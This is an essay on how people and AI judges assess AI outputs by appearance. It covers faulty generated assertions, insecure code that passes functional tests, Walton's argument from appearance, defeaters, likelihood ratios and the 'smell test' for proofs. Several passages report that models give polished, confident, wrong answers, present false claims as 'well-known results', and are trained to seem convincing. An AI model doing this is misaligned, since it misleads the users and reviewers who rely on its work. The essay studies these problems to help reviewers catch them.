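# Judging whether AI outputs are correct or safe from how they look

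## What it means to judge an output by its appearance

People judge an AI output by its appearance when they accept or reject it based on how it looks, such as whether the prose flows, the code is tidy, or the reasoning proceeds in numbered steps. AI models can do the same when developers use them to grade other models' work. These judgements are often right, and they save time because checking an answer properly can take longer than asking for it. They go wrong when a faulty output looks like a sound one.

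Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, give a small example to introduce an experiment with 86 programmers. A developer has to write and test the Python function `has_close_elements`, which takes a list of numbers and a threshold and returns True if any two of the numbers lie closer together than the threshold. To test it, the developer asks a language model for an assertion, a line of code that stops the program with an error whenever a stated condition fails. In the model's reply, `ret` stands for whatever the function returned. The comments on the right are additions, and they give the reading that comes first to mind:

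```python
assert not ret or any(        # either the function returned False, or
    abs(j - i) < threshold    # some gap is smaller than the threshold
    for i in numbers          # between one number in the list
    for j in numbers          # and another one,
    if i != j)                # never setting a number against itself
```

The assertion looks complete, but it rejects some correct results. Its last condition seems meant to stop a number from being compared with itself, which would always count as "close" because the distance is zero. But `i` and `j` are the numbers themselves rather than their positions in the list, so the condition excludes every pair of equal numbers. For the list [2.0, 2.0] and a threshold of 0.1, the right answer is True because the two numbers are zero apart. The assertion has no pair left to compare, so it raises an error even when the result is correct.

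The function comes from OpenAI's *HumanEval*, a set of 164 programming problems for testing models that write code. The reference solution compares positions. One of the official tests also uses a threshold of 0.1, with a list in which 2.0 occurs twice, and the assertion would reject the right answer to that test too.

The second fault is harder to see because it is a missing check. When the function returns False, `not ret` is true, so the condition holds whatever the list contains. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) distinguish between an assertion's correctness and its completeness. An assertion is correct if a right implementation never fails it. It is complete to the degree that it catches wrong implementations, which they measure as the fraction of faulty versions of the program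 that fail it. The assertion `true` is correct by this definition but catches nothing. The assertion for `has_close_elements` is neither correct nor fully complete. OpenAI's reference solution fails it on [2.0, 2.0], while a function that returns False for every list always passes it.

### Surface cues and surface judgements

A surface cue is a feature that a reviewer can see without checking the content, such as fluency, confident tone, tidy formatting, length or familiar structure. In the assertion, the cues are the word `threshold` in the expected place and the familiar shape of a loop over pairs. A reviewer makes a surface judgement when they use surface cues to decide that an output is correct or safe, without an independent check.

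Reading an output can be a way of checking it. Someone who reads the assertion and works through [2.0, 2.0] in their head has checked it, at least for that input. Noting only that all the expected parts are present is a judgement of appearance, even if it takes just as long.

Some evaluators separate a cue from the content. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), one prompt has a model rate the fluency of worked solutions to mathematics problems on a scale of 1 to 5, using criteria such as grammar, punctuation and readable notation. The prompt includes the line "Fluency does NOT evaluate correctness", so a wrong solution can earn a 5. Length is another such cue, and *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) examines how it affects people's ability to spot errors in a model's answer.

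The idea is older than language models. In *Credibility and Computing Technology*, Tseng and Fogg (1999) described four reasons people believe a computer. "Surface credibility" comes from simple inspection. For example, a web page may seem trustworthy because of its layout, or a handheld device because it feels solid. "Reputed credibility" comes from what third parties report. In one experiment they cite, people found a technology more credible when it was labeled a "specialist". "Experienced credibility" comes from first-hand use over time, and "presumed credibility" from general assumptions about computers.

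Only surface credibility corresponds to surface judgement. A developer who accepts the assertion because the model's last fifty were fine is relying on its track record. That may be quite reasonable, but it is a judgement about the model, and it would be the same whether the assertion was faulty or corrected. A check must be able to give different results for the two versions. Running them on [2.0, 2.0] does this, because only the faulty version produces an error.

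In practice people mix these grounds. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 506 accounts in which researchers recalled one task they had given to an AI tool and how they decided that the result was acceptable. Some named several methods: running the code came up in 52.8% of accounts, inspecting its output in 22.5%, reading the code in 19.4%, a test suite in only 2.8% and another person's review in 2.0%. Running code is a real check, though sometimes only of whether it crashes. Several respondents treated plots as almost self-validating, and one wrote that a plot was "literally visually validated". That seems fair if the task was to recolour the bars, because the request was about appearance. But a plot of the wrong data can look just as good, so its appearance doesn't show whether the bars have the right heights.

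Reviewers judge prose answers, code, and reasoning traces by their appearance. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its answer. The reviewers include ordinary users, who decide whether to act on an answer, and code reviewers, who decide whether a change goes into a product. Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers use their preferences to train models, so a rater who is swayed by a surface cue can affect far more than one verdict. AI reviewers are language models that judge the outputs of people or other models.

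Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) offers some evidence about ordinary users. It covers 9,830 conversations with its model Claude during one week, of which 1,209 produced an artifact such as a document, an app or a piece of code. Users gave more instructions in those conversations than in the others, but they checked facts less often (by 3.7 percentage points) and questioned the model's reasoning less often (by 3.1 points). One explanation is that work which looks finished discourages questions. Anthropic lists others: the tasks may have needed less factual precision, or users may have tested the artifacts outside the chat, where the study could not observe them. The figures are consistent with users judging outputs by their appearance, but they do not establish that users do so.

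### Correct and safe

An output is correct if it does what the task requires, and safe if using it causes no unacceptable harm. It can have either property without the other.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, describe a case of code that is correct but unsafe. They asked coding agents to rebuild parts of real programs from specifications that did not cover security, then graded the results with hidden tests for function and for security. In one task, the model Kimi-K3 had to rewrite a component that imports archives of files in YAML, a text format for structured data. The model compiled the program and ran 33 checks of its own. Its code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it read the files with a default loader that acts on type tags inside them, which lets whoever wrote the file influence what kinds of object the program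 creates. Two other models used the restricted loader from the same library and passed every test. With ordinary archives, a user would see no difference between the versions.

In the opposite case, an importer that refuses every file would keep out every attacker but import nothing. Wu and colleagues don't count security alone as success, because an attempt that implements nothing passes every security test.

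Correctness and safety are worth distinguishing, though one could object that the vulnerable importer was never correct, since nobody who asks for an importer wants one that strangers can exploit. The international standard for software quality, ISO/IEC 25010, gives the objection some support. According to arc42's summary of the standard, *ISO/IEC 25010*, "functional suitability" covers implied needs as well as stated ones. But the standard also separates the properties. The Bureau of Indian Standards, which adopted the 2023 revision, lists the addition of safety as a separate quality characteristic among the main changes. The distinction also helps reviewers because the two properties require different evidence. Ordinary use reveals many failures of function, but a security hole may have no visible effect until someone attacks it. Safety also covers more than software security. For example,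 accurate instructions for making a nerve agent are correct but unsafe.

### Verdicts and errors

A reviewer can accept or reject an output that is either correct or wrong, which gives four possible outcomes. Tseng and Fogg drew up a similar matrix in 1999. In their terms, a "gullibility error" is believing a computer product that is not credible, and an "incredulity error" is disbelieving one that is. They observed that schools and other institutions worked to reduce gullibility, but no outside group had tried to reduce incredulity.

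Suppose a reviewer looks at 100 outputs, of which 90 are correct and 10 are wrong. The numbers are invented.

| | 90 correct outputs | 10 wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | 81 | 5 (false acceptances) |
| Reviewer rejects | 9 (false rejections) | 5 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts, here 5 out of 10, or 50%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects, here 9 out of 90, or 10%. False trust is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, here 5 out of 86, or 5.8%. The false acceptance rate and false trust are easy to confuse because they count the same five outputs, but they divide by different totals. The false acceptance rate is the relevant measure for assessing the reviewer, while false trust is more relevant to someone about to use an accepted output.

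This reviewer's accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 86%. A second reviewer who accepts everything without looking scores 90%. The table below compares the two on this batch and on one in which half of the outputs are wrong. The last column shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct outputs accepted and the share of wrong outputs rejected.

| Reviewer and batch | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | False trust | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
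|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at each output; 90 correct, 10 wrong | 50% | 10% | 5.8% | 86% | 70% |
| Accepts everything; 90 correct, 10 wrong | 100% | 0% | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Looks at each output; 50 correct, 50 wrong | 50% | 10% | 35.7% | 70% | 70% |
| Accepts everything; 50 correct, 50 wrong | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The reviewer who judges by appearance is no worse on the second batch, but false trust rises from about 6% to 36% because that batch contains more wrong outputs. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, make this argument about the judges, human or AI, that developers use to evaluate models. They recommend balanced accuracy because it does not change with the share of outputs that are wrong. It also scores a reviewer who accepts everything no higher than one who decides by coin toss.

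One of their cases has 1,000 model responses, 83 of which break a safety policy. The first judge misses 20 of the violations and the second misses 36, but the second has higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, because it raises fewer false alarms. Balanced accuracy puts the first judge ahead, 81% to 75%. A judge that passed all 1,000 responses would have beaten both on accuracy, with 91.7%. Balanced accuracy gives the two error rates equal weight. If a missed violation does far more or far less harm than a false alarm, a reviewer should weight the error rates accordingly.

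Collot and colleagues also work out how a weak judge affects comparisons between models. The measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by Youden's J, which is 1 minus both error rates. For the reviewer who looks, J is 1 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If the two batches in the table came from two models, one would truly be 40 points better than the other (90% correct against 50%), but the reviewer would accept 86 outputs from one and 70 from the other, a gap of 16 points. For the reviewer who accepts everything, J is zero and the models look identical.

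The same table works for safety, with "safe" and "unsafe" in place of "correct" and "wrong", but it needs its own counts. Consider a user who accepts any code that works. Wu and colleagues tested code from the model GPT-5.6-Sol on 450 tasks. It passed the functional tests on 89.1% of them, but passed both the functional and security tests on only 24.7%. By those tests, the user's false trust would be zero for correctness and about 72% for safety. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports 94.2% functional and 86.7% both functional and secure for the coding agent Claude Code on 48 other tasks, which would put the same user's false trust for safety at about 8%. The choice of tasks probably explains much of the gap. Wu and colleagues built every task around a vulnerability that had occurred in a real program, and favoured the harder of the publicly recorded ones,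 so 72% is not an estimate for everyday code.

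## The argument from appearance and how it can be defeated

A reviewer who accepts an output because it looks right is making an argument, usually too quickly to notice the steps. Walton (2006), a philosopher who catalogued patterns of everyday reasoning, set out the form of this argument in *Argument from Appearance*. He classed it as defeasible, meaning that it gives real but provisional support, which new information can remove. He also gave two standard "critical questions" that the argument must withstand to keep its force. The table shows his wording, with the questions lightly condensed, beside the example "this patch looks correct, so it is correct", where a patch is a proposed change to a program.

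| | Walton's form | The patch |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | It appears that this object could be classified under verbal category C. | It appears that this patch could be classified as correct. |
| Conclusion | This object can be classified under verbal category C. | This patch can be classified as correct. |
| Misleading appearance? | Could the appearance that it belongs under C be misleading for some reason? | Could the patch look correct for some reason other than being correct? |
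| Better category? | Even if it looks like a C, might it be more justifiable to classify it under another category D? | Might it be more justifiable to call it a change that hides the bug without fixing it? |

After classifying something, people usually draw a further conclusion from the classification. A reviewer deciding what to do with a patch, for example, goes from "it is correct" to "so I may merge it" (add it to the product). Walton calls this step the argument from verbal classification. The first premise is that if a thing falls under category C, it has property F. The second is that this particular thing falls under C, and the conclusion is that it has F.

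The strength of that step depends on the conditional. All bears are animals, so anyone who has correctly identified a bear can conclude that it is an animal. Walton contrasts this with a bond that pays two percent a year. That is normally a poor return, but there could be exceptions, so the conclusion that the bond is a poor investment is defeasible. The conclusion that a correct patch should be merged is also defeasible, because the patch may still open a security hole or duplicate a change that a colleague merged yesterday. Walton's critical questions are whether the thing definitely has property F, and whether the classification holds strongly or is open to doubt. A reviewer who has only looked at the patch has weak grounds for classifying it as correct.

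The two steps can fail when chained, even if each usually holds on its own. Lumer (2022), in *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes*, points out that "most As are B, and most Bs are C" does not imply that most As are C. Suppose a company has 1,000 correct patches, of which 900 are fit to merge and 100 contain security holes. Suppose 100 of its patches look correct, and 90 of those are correct. All 90 could be among the 100 with security holes. Then none of the patches that look correct would be fit to merge, although each step holds nine times out of ten. This is an extreme case, but a milder version could arise wherever the short, familiar code that looks right also tends to omit security checks.

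Going by appearance can still be reasonable. Walton borrows an example from *Logical Dialectics* (2002), by the logician Henry Prakken, in which someone concludes that a document is an affidavit (a sworn written statement) because it looks like one. Walton thinks this is reasonable in some settings, such as when the document lies in a pile of affidavits for a trial and the pile comes from a source that normally contains only affidavits. There may be no time to check every formal requirement, and little may depend on the answer. Without evidence to the contrary, it is sensible to treat the document as an affidavit and reconsider if a closer reading turns up a defect.

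If a model's changes to code comments have nearly always been fine, and a bad one would only confuse a colleague for a minute, a glance is probably enough. A change to the code that authorises payments might look just as tidy, but a mistake there could do far more harm, and a good record on comments is little evidence that the model handles payment code well.

### The snake, the rope and three grades of plausibility

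Walton traces the argument back to Carneades, a sceptic who led the Academy in Athens in the second century BC. Sceptics denied that anyone could know things beyond doubt, so they had to explain how a sceptic could decide anything. According to the later writer Sextus Empiricus, Carneades answered that people can act on what is plausible without claiming to know it.

In his example, a man in a dimly lit room sees a coiled object on the floor. It could be a rope or a snake, and a snake's bite could kill him, so he treats it as a snake and jumps over it. He then looks back and sees that it has not moved. A snake probably would have moved, so he drops that idea and provisionally accepts that the object is a rope. To test this he prods it with a stick. It still does not move, and he accepts the rope with more confidence. (Walton tells the opening in two ways. In one version the man takes the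 object for a snake at once; in the other it looks like a rope at first, and he then considers that in such poor light it might be a snake.)

Carneades distinguished three grades of plausibility. A proposition is plausible to a person if it appears true. It is more plausible if it is also stable, meaning that it fits with other things the person accepts because they appear true. It is most plausible if the person has also tested it.

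A hypothetical patch can go through the same grades. A payroll program counts the days in a pay period by subtracting the first date from the last, so 1 to 31 January comes out as 30 days. A coding model proposes adding one to the result.

- **Appears true.** The change is a single tidy line, in the place where an experienced programmer would expect this kind of mistake. The reviewer has a surface judgement and nothing more.
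- **Fits with other things accepted.** The reviewer reads the documentation, which counts both dates as working days, and the bug report, which complains of one missing day. Both agree with the patch. Had the reviewer found that the payslip code already adds a day, the patch would have lost its plausibility here, because January would then have 32 days.
- **Has been tested.** The reviewer runs the program on 1 to 31 January and gets 31. A period that starts and ends on the same date gives 1.

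The middle grade, fitting in with other things we accept, is easy to overrate when judging AI outputs. The fit is evidence only if those other things have some independent support. If the same model wrote the patch, the documentation and the summary of the bug, all three may agree because they share a mistake.

Testing leaves room for error too. Walton notes that the object on the floor could be a dead, sedated or toy snake, and prodding it with a stick would not distinguish any of these from a rope. Similarly, neither of the reviewer's payroll tests could have shown an error that would occur if some records included a time of day and the program counted only whole days when it subtracted. From Friday at 18:00 to Monday at 09:00 is two days and fifteen hours, so the patched program would return 3, although the period touches four dates.

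### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

The man stops believing the object is a snake because he learns something that suggests it isn't one. A person can also give up a conclusion after learning something about the evidence for it. Walton takes this distinction from the philosopher John Pollock. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true.

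In Pollock's example, an object looks red, which is normally a good reason to believe that it is red. Then the observer learns that a red light is shining on it, and that red light can make things of other colours look red. The object's look no longer supports the belief that it is red, so the observer should withdraw that belief. But the observer has no reason to think that the object is some other colour, since red things also look red under red light.

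For the payroll patch, a failed test is a rebutting defeater. If the program returns 32 days for January, the reviewer has a reason to think the patch is wrong. If the reviewer instead learns that the developer trained the model to produce answers that people find convincing, that is an undercutting defeater, like the red light, because a wrong patch from this model might look as convincing as a correct one.

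Reviewers can misuse an undercutting defeater in two ways. They might reject the patch because of how the developer trained the model, treating that information as evidence of a bug. Or they might dismiss the information because nobody has found a bug, and keep trusting an appearance that is no longer good evidence. The reasonable response is to set the appearance aside and judge the patch on other evidence, such as a test or the model's record on similar tasks. Knowing how the model was trained does not make a passed test weaker evidence, unless the model could have seen or altered the test.

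In Pollock's example, learning that a red light is shining on an object removes all the support its red look gave for believing it is red. Training may remove only part of the support that a patch's look gives for believing it is correct, if wrong patches come to look better but correct ones still look better on average. A likelihood ratio, which compares how often a cue appears on correct and on wrong outputs, can represent this partial loss.

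A defeater can itself be defeated. The assertion for `has_close_elements` in the previous section raises an error on the list [2.0, 2.0] even when the function correctly returns True. A programmer who saw only the error would take it as a reason to think the function wrong. Discovering that the assertion excludes equal numbers would give the programmer an undercutting defeater for that reason, and the case for the function would be as strong as it was before the test. Prakken (2017), in *Argument*, describes formal logics that build on this idea, in which an argument warrants its conclusion only if someone can defend it against counterarguments.

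Walton observes that an undercutting defeater plays much the same role as a critical question. Asking whether the appearance could be misleading can reveal undercutting defeaters. Asking whether another category fits the output better is more likely to reveal rebutting ones, because a patch that only hides the bug cannot also be a correct fix.

### When an error is dangerous on one side only

The man in the dim room jumps before he has any evidence that favours the snake. Walton thought that neither Carneades nor Pollock could easily represent this step, and explained it with what he called the equiplausibility principle. When neither of two hypotheses is more plausible, and acting on one is dangerous while acting on the other is harmless, a person should, other things being equal, act on the harmless one. The man should therefore jump, because he may die if he treats a snake as a rope, whereas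 jumping away from a rope is merely unnecessary.

The principle is about what to do, and people can follow it without believing the hypothesis they act on. In Walton's example of a shop robbery, the clerk sees what looks like the handle of a handgun in the robber's pocket but cannot see the rest of the object. It is prudent for her to act as though it is a gun, whether or not she believes it is.

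This is why a reviewer who follows the principle will often be stricter about "looks safe" than about "looks correct". If the reviewer cannot tell whether the payroll patch is right, merging it could pay people for the wrong number of days, but rejecting it could leave in place an existing mistake that also pays them wrongly. Either choice could do harm, so the principle doesn't settle what to do. The archive importer from the previous section is different. It worked on ordinary files but used a loader that attackers could exploit, and a reviewer who cannot tell whether that loader is safe can switch to the restricted one from the same library. An unnecessary switch would only take a few minutes, while keeping an unsafe loader could let an attacker into the system. The reviewer should therefore treat the code as unsafe until there is better evidence of its safety than its appearance.

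The difference comes from how much harm an error can do, and a correctness error can sometimes do as much harm as a safety error. A program that calculates drug doses may be dangerous simply because it is incorrect, so a reviewer should be as strict about its arithmetic as about a security hole.

As Walton states it, the principle is also only a tie-breaker, and most decisions about safety are not ties. A reviewer may think the importer is quite likely safe and still have good reason to change the loader. Let *p* be the probability that the code is unsafe, *H* the harm from accepting unsafe code, and *C* the loss from replacing safe code needlessly. Replacing the code has the lower expected loss when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *H*). If *H* and *C* are equal, the threshold is 50%, which is a tie. If *H* is 99 times *C*, the threshold is 1%. Walton's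 principle leads to the right decision when *p* is 50%, but it does not cover the range between 1% and 50%, where a careful reviewer should also replace the code.

Walton would probably have resisted this extension, because he doubted that people could realistically attach numbers to such judgements. But a reviewer doesn't need precise numbers to judge roughly whether the chance of harm is small enough, given how bad the harm would be. Lumer makes the related complaint that Walton's schemes for practical decisions provide no way to weigh the importance of different consequences.

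### Does the scheme justify the conclusion?

So far this account has assumed that an output's looking correct gives some support for believing that it is correct. Philosophers disagree about what kind of support this is, and about whether a scheme like Walton's can provide any.

On Walton's reading, Pollock treats this kind of reasoning as inductive. "Things that look red are normally red" would then be a generalisation from experience, and its strength would depend on how often it holds. Walton objects that "normally" depends on what people can reasonably expect in a given context, and that they cannot realistically turn such expectations into probabilities. Walton, Reed and Macagno, in *Argumentation Schemes* (2008), therefore put defeasible arguments in a third category, separate from deductive and inductive ones.

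Blair (1998), in *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning*, concedes that he cannot sharply separate this third category from induction, since new information can overturn conclusions of both kinds. He also disputes Walton's view that such arguments are always tentative. For example, the case for taking ibuprofen is very strong if a doctor prescribes it after examining the patient's knee, the advice is standard, and none of the usual reasons against the drug apply.

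Walton's reason for avoiding probabilities seems weaker for AI outputs than for snakes and affidavits, because researchers can collect a thousand patches that reviewers thought correct and count how many were. But a reviewer judging one patch in an unfamiliar program may have no count that fits the case, and would then have to rely on the kind of rough expectations Walton had in mind.

Blair also asks what gives the schemes their force, since the fact that people argue in these patterns does not show that they argue well. He answers that it would be inconsistent to accept the premises and the scheme but reject the conclusion without suggesting anything that might defeat it. That would treat the less plausible option as the more plausible one. This explains why someone who accepts a scheme should follow it, but not why they should accept it. Blair recognises this and says that each scheme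 needs its own explanation. For expert opinion, he points to the link between expertise, knowledge and truth.

The argument from appearance would need a similar link between looking correct and being correct. Such a link is plausible for code that people write, because a programmer who understands a problem well enough to solve it will often write a clear and orderly solution. A language model can learn to write clear and orderly code from examples, and how often that code is correct is an open question. So a reviewer who has learned to trust tidy code from colleagues cannot assume that tidy code from a model deserves the same trust.

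Lumer goes further, requiring a good argument to guarantee that its conclusion is true, close to the truth or at least probable. Lumer examined the 104 schemes and sub-schemes collected by Walton and colleagues and judged 79 of them invalid by this standard. Eighteen of the 79 needed only simple additions, mostly a missing statistical premise, while 57 had no easy repair. These classifications are Lumer's own, and a defender of Walton could reply that the standard is too demanding for arguments that are meant to be provisional. More recently, *The Epistemic/Epistemological Theory of Argument* (Lumer, 2026) requires every good argument to rest on a principle linked to truth, such as the principle that a proposition is true if it follows logically from true premises.

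Lumer repairs one of Walton's schemes, the argument from a source who is in a position to know, by adding premises. One gives the proportion of cases in which such a source is right, which Lumer puts at about 95% for illustration. Another requires that the person has no better information about the case. The conclusion is then that the source's statement has a probability of 0.95. The argument from appearance can take the same form:

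1. This patch looks correct to the reviewer.
2. Of the patches in this batch that look correct to this reviewer, a certain share are correct.
3. The reviewer has no better information about this patch.
4. So the probability that this patch is correct equals that share.

The share in the second premise is one minus false trust, the proportion of accepted outputs that are wrong. In the invented example from the previous section, the same reviewer had a false trust of 5.8% when 90 of 100 outputs were correct, and 35.7% when 50 were. The probability in the conclusion would therefore be about 94% for a patch from the first batch and 64% for one from the second, even if the two patches looked exactly alike. Walton's scheme includes this difference only as a possible answer to one of the critical questions. That seems a weakness when reviewers use the scheme on AI outputs, because the share of wrong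 outputs can vary a lot between models and tasks.

Walton objected to this kind of repair. If two equally credible people contradict each other, a simple probabilistic version would give a high probability to both a statement and its opposite, which is impossible. The same would happen if a patch looked correct to one good reviewer and wrong to another. Lumer replies that the premise about better information rules this out. Once someone knows both verdicts, neither alone is the best information available, so the person has to use both. This answers the objection, but it may leave the person with no useful probability until someone has counted how often patches with split verdicts are correct.

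### Walton's best reply

Walton knew that the schemes needed a justification, and in *Justification of Argumentation Schemes* (2005) he asked what form it should take. Two later papers provide most of the material for a defence of the schemes.

Robert Pinto argued that a scheme cannot be what gives an argument its force, because some arguments that fit a scheme give no support. *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions* (Godden and Walton, 2007) replies that the same reasoning would count against deductive logic, since a valid argument with a false premise also fails to establish its conclusion. Godden and Walton regard a scheme as a standard of evidence. An argument that meets it creates a presumption in normal circumstances, as long as nothing is known that defeats it. This is a good answer to Pinto but a weaker one to Lumer, because logicians can prove that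 a valid form never leads from truth to falsehood, while showing that appearance is a good guide in normal circumstances requires finding out what is normal for the outputs in question.

Godden and Walton's account of the burden of proof, the duty to back up a claim, is more useful to a reviewer. On the older view, asking a critical question shifted the burden back to the person making the argument. This seemed to let a critic block any argument by asking more questions. They distinguish between asking a question to probe an argument and asking it as an objection. A probing question needs no support, and it suspends the argument until it gets a satisfactory answer. But a brief answer may be enough, and the critic then has to show what is wrong with it. A critic who asks a question as an objection implicitly makes a claim and has to support it.

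Suppose a reviewer asks a colleague whether the payroll patch could be misleading, and she replies that she has checked the documentation and knows of no reason to think so. The presumption in favour of the patch then returns. To press the point, the reviewer has to offer something specific, such as the records that include a time of day. Godden and Walton add that people can settle a defeasible argument only relative to the information they have at the time, so it is never closed for good.

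This arrangement works less well when a language model supplies the answers. A model can easily generate a fluent reply to every question, while the reviewer has to work to show that a reply is inadequate. A reviewer who accepts replies because they sound reasonable is still judging by appearance. Walton's snake example suggests a partial remedy. He holds that when only one of the possible mistakes is dangerous, the danger shifts the burden of proof. Whoever wants to merge a security-critical patch should therefore have to show that it is safe, and a plausible answer from the model should not be enough.

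Lumer objects to making the quality of an argument depend on a dialogue. A bad argument does not improve because the listener is too trusting to question it. If a question exposes a mistake, the mistake was there before anyone asked, and a person can check an argument alone. On this view, critical questions are only useful reminders of where to look. This seems right about whether a patch is correct, since the bug in the time-of-day records exists whether or not anyone asks about it. The objection is less decisive about whether a reviewer acted reasonably in accepting the patch. Pinto (2013), in *Truth and the virtue of arguments*, revisits his earlier proposal that good arguments should preserve entitlement rather than truth. Under that proposal, a reviewer who made sensible checks could be entitled to accept a patch that turns out to be wrong.

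The strongest support for Walton's side comes from Walton and Sartor (2013), who justify the schemes by their purpose. People have limited time and information, and need ways of reasoning that guide them towards true beliefs and good choices. As Lumer reports the argument, a scheme is justified if people do better by adopting it, and dropping its conclusions when they have reasons against them, than without it. For expert opinion, Walton and Sartor cite the causal connection between expertise and true belief, and the fact that people usually say what they believe.

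Lumer welcomes this as a major step forward but finds it incomplete, because Walton and Sartor only sketch the case for one scheme and compare using it with not using it, rather than with the best alternative. The choice of comparison matters for reviewers too. Accepting patches that look correct may well be better than accepting patches at random, but a reviewer can usually also run a test, ask for a second opinion or reject the patch. Which is best depends on how often good-looking patches are wrong, how much work a check takes, and how much harm a mistake would do. Those facts differ between models and tasks, so a defence of the scheme along Walton and Sartor's lines would have to be made separately for each kind of output.

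## How much a good appearance is worth as evidence

How strongly a good appearance supports a verdict depends on how often wrong outputs look good too. Walton's argument from sign comes closer to this point than his argument from appearance does. As Blair quotes it in *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning*, the first premise is that a sign is present, and the second is that something else is generally true when that sign is present in this kind of situation. The conclusion is that the other thing is true here. Walton's examples include inferring from bear tracks in the snow that a bear passed this way, from a falling barometer that a storm is coming, and from a man biting his nails that he is worried. "This proof is polished, so it is correct" has the same form.

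Some of these signs are better evidence than others. Blair points out that it takes a bear's paw to make a bear track, whereas people can bite their nails without being worried. Walton's critical questions for the scheme are how strongly the sign correlates with the thing, and whether something else would better account for the sign. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that generates critical questions about political debates, lists a more pointed version, which is whether the sign could be present without the conclusion being true. A polished AI output could always be incorrect or unsafe, so a reviewer needs to ask how often polished outputs are.

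The scheme's second premise can be true of a feature that has no connection to correctness. If 95% of a model's outputs are correct, then polished outputs are probably "generally correct", but so are outputs that the model wrote on a Tuesday. To find out whether polish is evidence, the reviewer has to compare how often it appears on correct outputs and on wrong ones.

### From a sign to a likelihood ratio

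The likelihood ratio makes this comparison. It is the share of correct outputs that have the cue, divided by the share of wrong outputs that have it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the ratio with the share of outputs that are correct to begin with, known as the base rate. The rule is simplest in odds, where 80% correct means odds of 4 to 1:

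odds that a polished output is correct = odds that any output is correct × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 80% of a model's outputs are correct and that 90% of the correct ones look polished. If 30% of the wrong ones also look polished, the likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3. Polish then raises the odds that an output is correct from 4:1 to 12:1, which is a probability of 92%. If 85% of the wrong ones look polished, the ratio is only 1.06 and the probability is 81%, barely above the initial 80%. The table repeats the calculation for a model that is right half the time. All the numbers are invented.

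| Outputs that are correct | Wrong outputs that look polished | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a polished output is correct | Chance that an unpolished output is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 3 | 92% | 36% |
| 80% | 85% | 1.06 | 81% | 73% |
| 50% | 30% | 3 | 75% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 85% | 1.06 | 51% | 40% |

In every row, 90% of correct outputs look polished, so a reviewer who knows only this can't tell which row applies. That depends on how often wrong outputs look polished too. The reviewer is likely to know least about the wrong outputs, because one that looks right can easily go unnoticed.

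The last column shows that a cue's absence can be more informative than its presence. In the second row, polish raises the probability by one point, but a lack of polish lowers it by seven. So a reviewer might reasonably check a messy output more closely without trusting a tidy one much more.

A reviewer's error rates also give the likelihood ratio if the reviewer accepts whatever looks good. The ratio is the share of correct outputs the reviewer accepts divided by the false acceptance rate. For the invented reviewer in the first section, it is 90/50, or 1.8.

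Reviewers usually see several cues at once, but they can multiply the cues' likelihood ratios only if the cues are independent of one another, both among correct outputs and among wrong ones. Suppose half of all outputs are correct, and fluent prose, a confident tone and tidy notation each have a likelihood ratio of 3. If the cues are independent, their combined ratio is 27, and an output with all three has a 96% probability of being correct. If the three always occur together because one style of writing produces them all, the combined ratio is still 3 and the probability is 75%. I expect most surface cues in AI text to be closer to the second case, since a model that writes fluently usually also formats neatly.

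### The smell test

Experienced readers have long used appearance as evidence, with some success. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, describe a "smell test" by which experienced mathematicians often sense how convincing a proof is well before they have checked its steps. People with good mathematical intuition tend to write largely correct proofs with mostly fixable errors, while people without it tend to leave enough superficial flaws that a reader can become suspicious before finding the serious mistake.

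On this account, a proof smells good partly because it seems to explain why its result holds, showing which steps matter most, which are new and which are routine. Such clarity is also some evidence that the proof is robust. A single wrong sign can invalidate a long calculation, but someone can probably fix the error if the overall strategy is clear and resembles strategies that have worked before.

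The test works because the author's understanding affects both how the work looks and whether it is correct. Tidy code from a colleague is a good sign for the same reason. In the table's terms, few wrong human proofs look polished to an expert, so the likelihood ratio is high.

A language model can produce work that looks competent without the understanding that used to go with it. Klowden and Tao note that AI-generated mathematics can appear flawless on the surface. They think this is to be expected, because developers design models to produce text that resembles correct human proofs. The same text may contain a basic mistake that a human mathematician would have unlearned early on, such as the claim that all odd numbers are prime. Walton's question of whether something else explains the sign applies here. If a model writes polished proofs whether or not it has solved the problem, its way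 of writing explains the polish, so the polish gives the reader little reason to think a proof is correct.

This argument is a reason to expect a lower likelihood ratio for AI text, but we can't use it to estimate the ratio. It also doesn't show whether training makes the problem worse.

Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) found in *IMProofBench* that mistakes in AI proofs were often hard to spot. They collected 77 research-level problems from mathematicians, gave them to models equipped with web search and mathematical software, and had each problem's author grade the proofs. A typical flawed proof contained just one false claim or simplifying assumption that made the problem much easier, and the model might confidently present it as a consequence of a "well-known result". Models almost never declined to answer, even on open problems. Different models sometimes took the same faulty shortcut,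 so a user who compared their answers could have mistaken a shared error for confirmation.

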